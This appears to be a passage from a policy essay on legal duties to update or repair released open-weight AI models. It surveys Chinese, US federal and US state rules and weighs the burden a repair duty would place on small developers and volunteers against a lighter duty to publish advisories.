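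Under China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI services, a company that offers such a service to the public and discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A Chinese chatbot company can therefore have a duty to repair its copy of a model even if the original developer does nothing.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess powerful models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The resulting framework exempts open models made by American companies, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption is odd because a developer can't withdraw a faulty open model as it could a closed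 one. It may be meant to keep American open models competitive with Chinese ones. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, none of them yet law: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. They would have a new regulator oversee the evaluation of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They focus on the decision to release a model, which suits open weights, but a block has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, which could encourage fixes or discourage companies from publishing weights at all.

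States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Reissued weights with major changes could therefore need a new report, but the law does not require developers to reissue weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims, and a frontier model bill has passed in Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). These laws apply to frontier models and would not cover Example-8B.

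A government that required updates would have trouble measuring the results. Developers have no central place from which to observe downloaded models, according to Tse and colleagues, who cite NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by the US standards institute on monitoring deployed AI systems. A regulator could check whether a developer had published a fix and notified the hub, but could not expect the developer to know how many operators had installed the fix. Tests of public derivatives and shared incident reports would provide partial evidence.

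### Who should have a duty to update?

Small developers have good reason to worry about update duties. Stability AI argued in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that an early draft of the AI Act would stifle them by treating powerful base models and small fine-tuned improvements alike. A duty to repair models could be harder on them than a duty to document them. For example, bartowski would have to rebuild and upload every quantised copy of Gemma 4 12B each time Google changed the weights. A volunteer with that legal obligation might stop publishing, and people with less powerful computers would lose a useful source of models.

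Large companies raise a related objection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, as Hedlin notes. A duty that applied only to American developers could therefore push users towards models it did not cover.

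These objections are much stronger against a duty to repair than against a duty to inform. Retraining a model can take weeks and may fail, whereas describing a known flaw and listing the affected files takes a few hours. A workable rule could require every commercial developer above a certain size to have a contact, state its support period and publish advisories. Only developers of widely used models would have to attempt a repair, and only during their stated support period. Volunteers could be exempt from both duties, and the hub could pass advisories on to them automatically.

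A developer could avoid the repair duty by promising no support. Buyers would still see this, and governments could refuse to buy such models for hospitals or other sensitive uses. Governments could also reward longer support. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluation. The proposal covers new releases, but its conditions could also include a promise to maintain old models.
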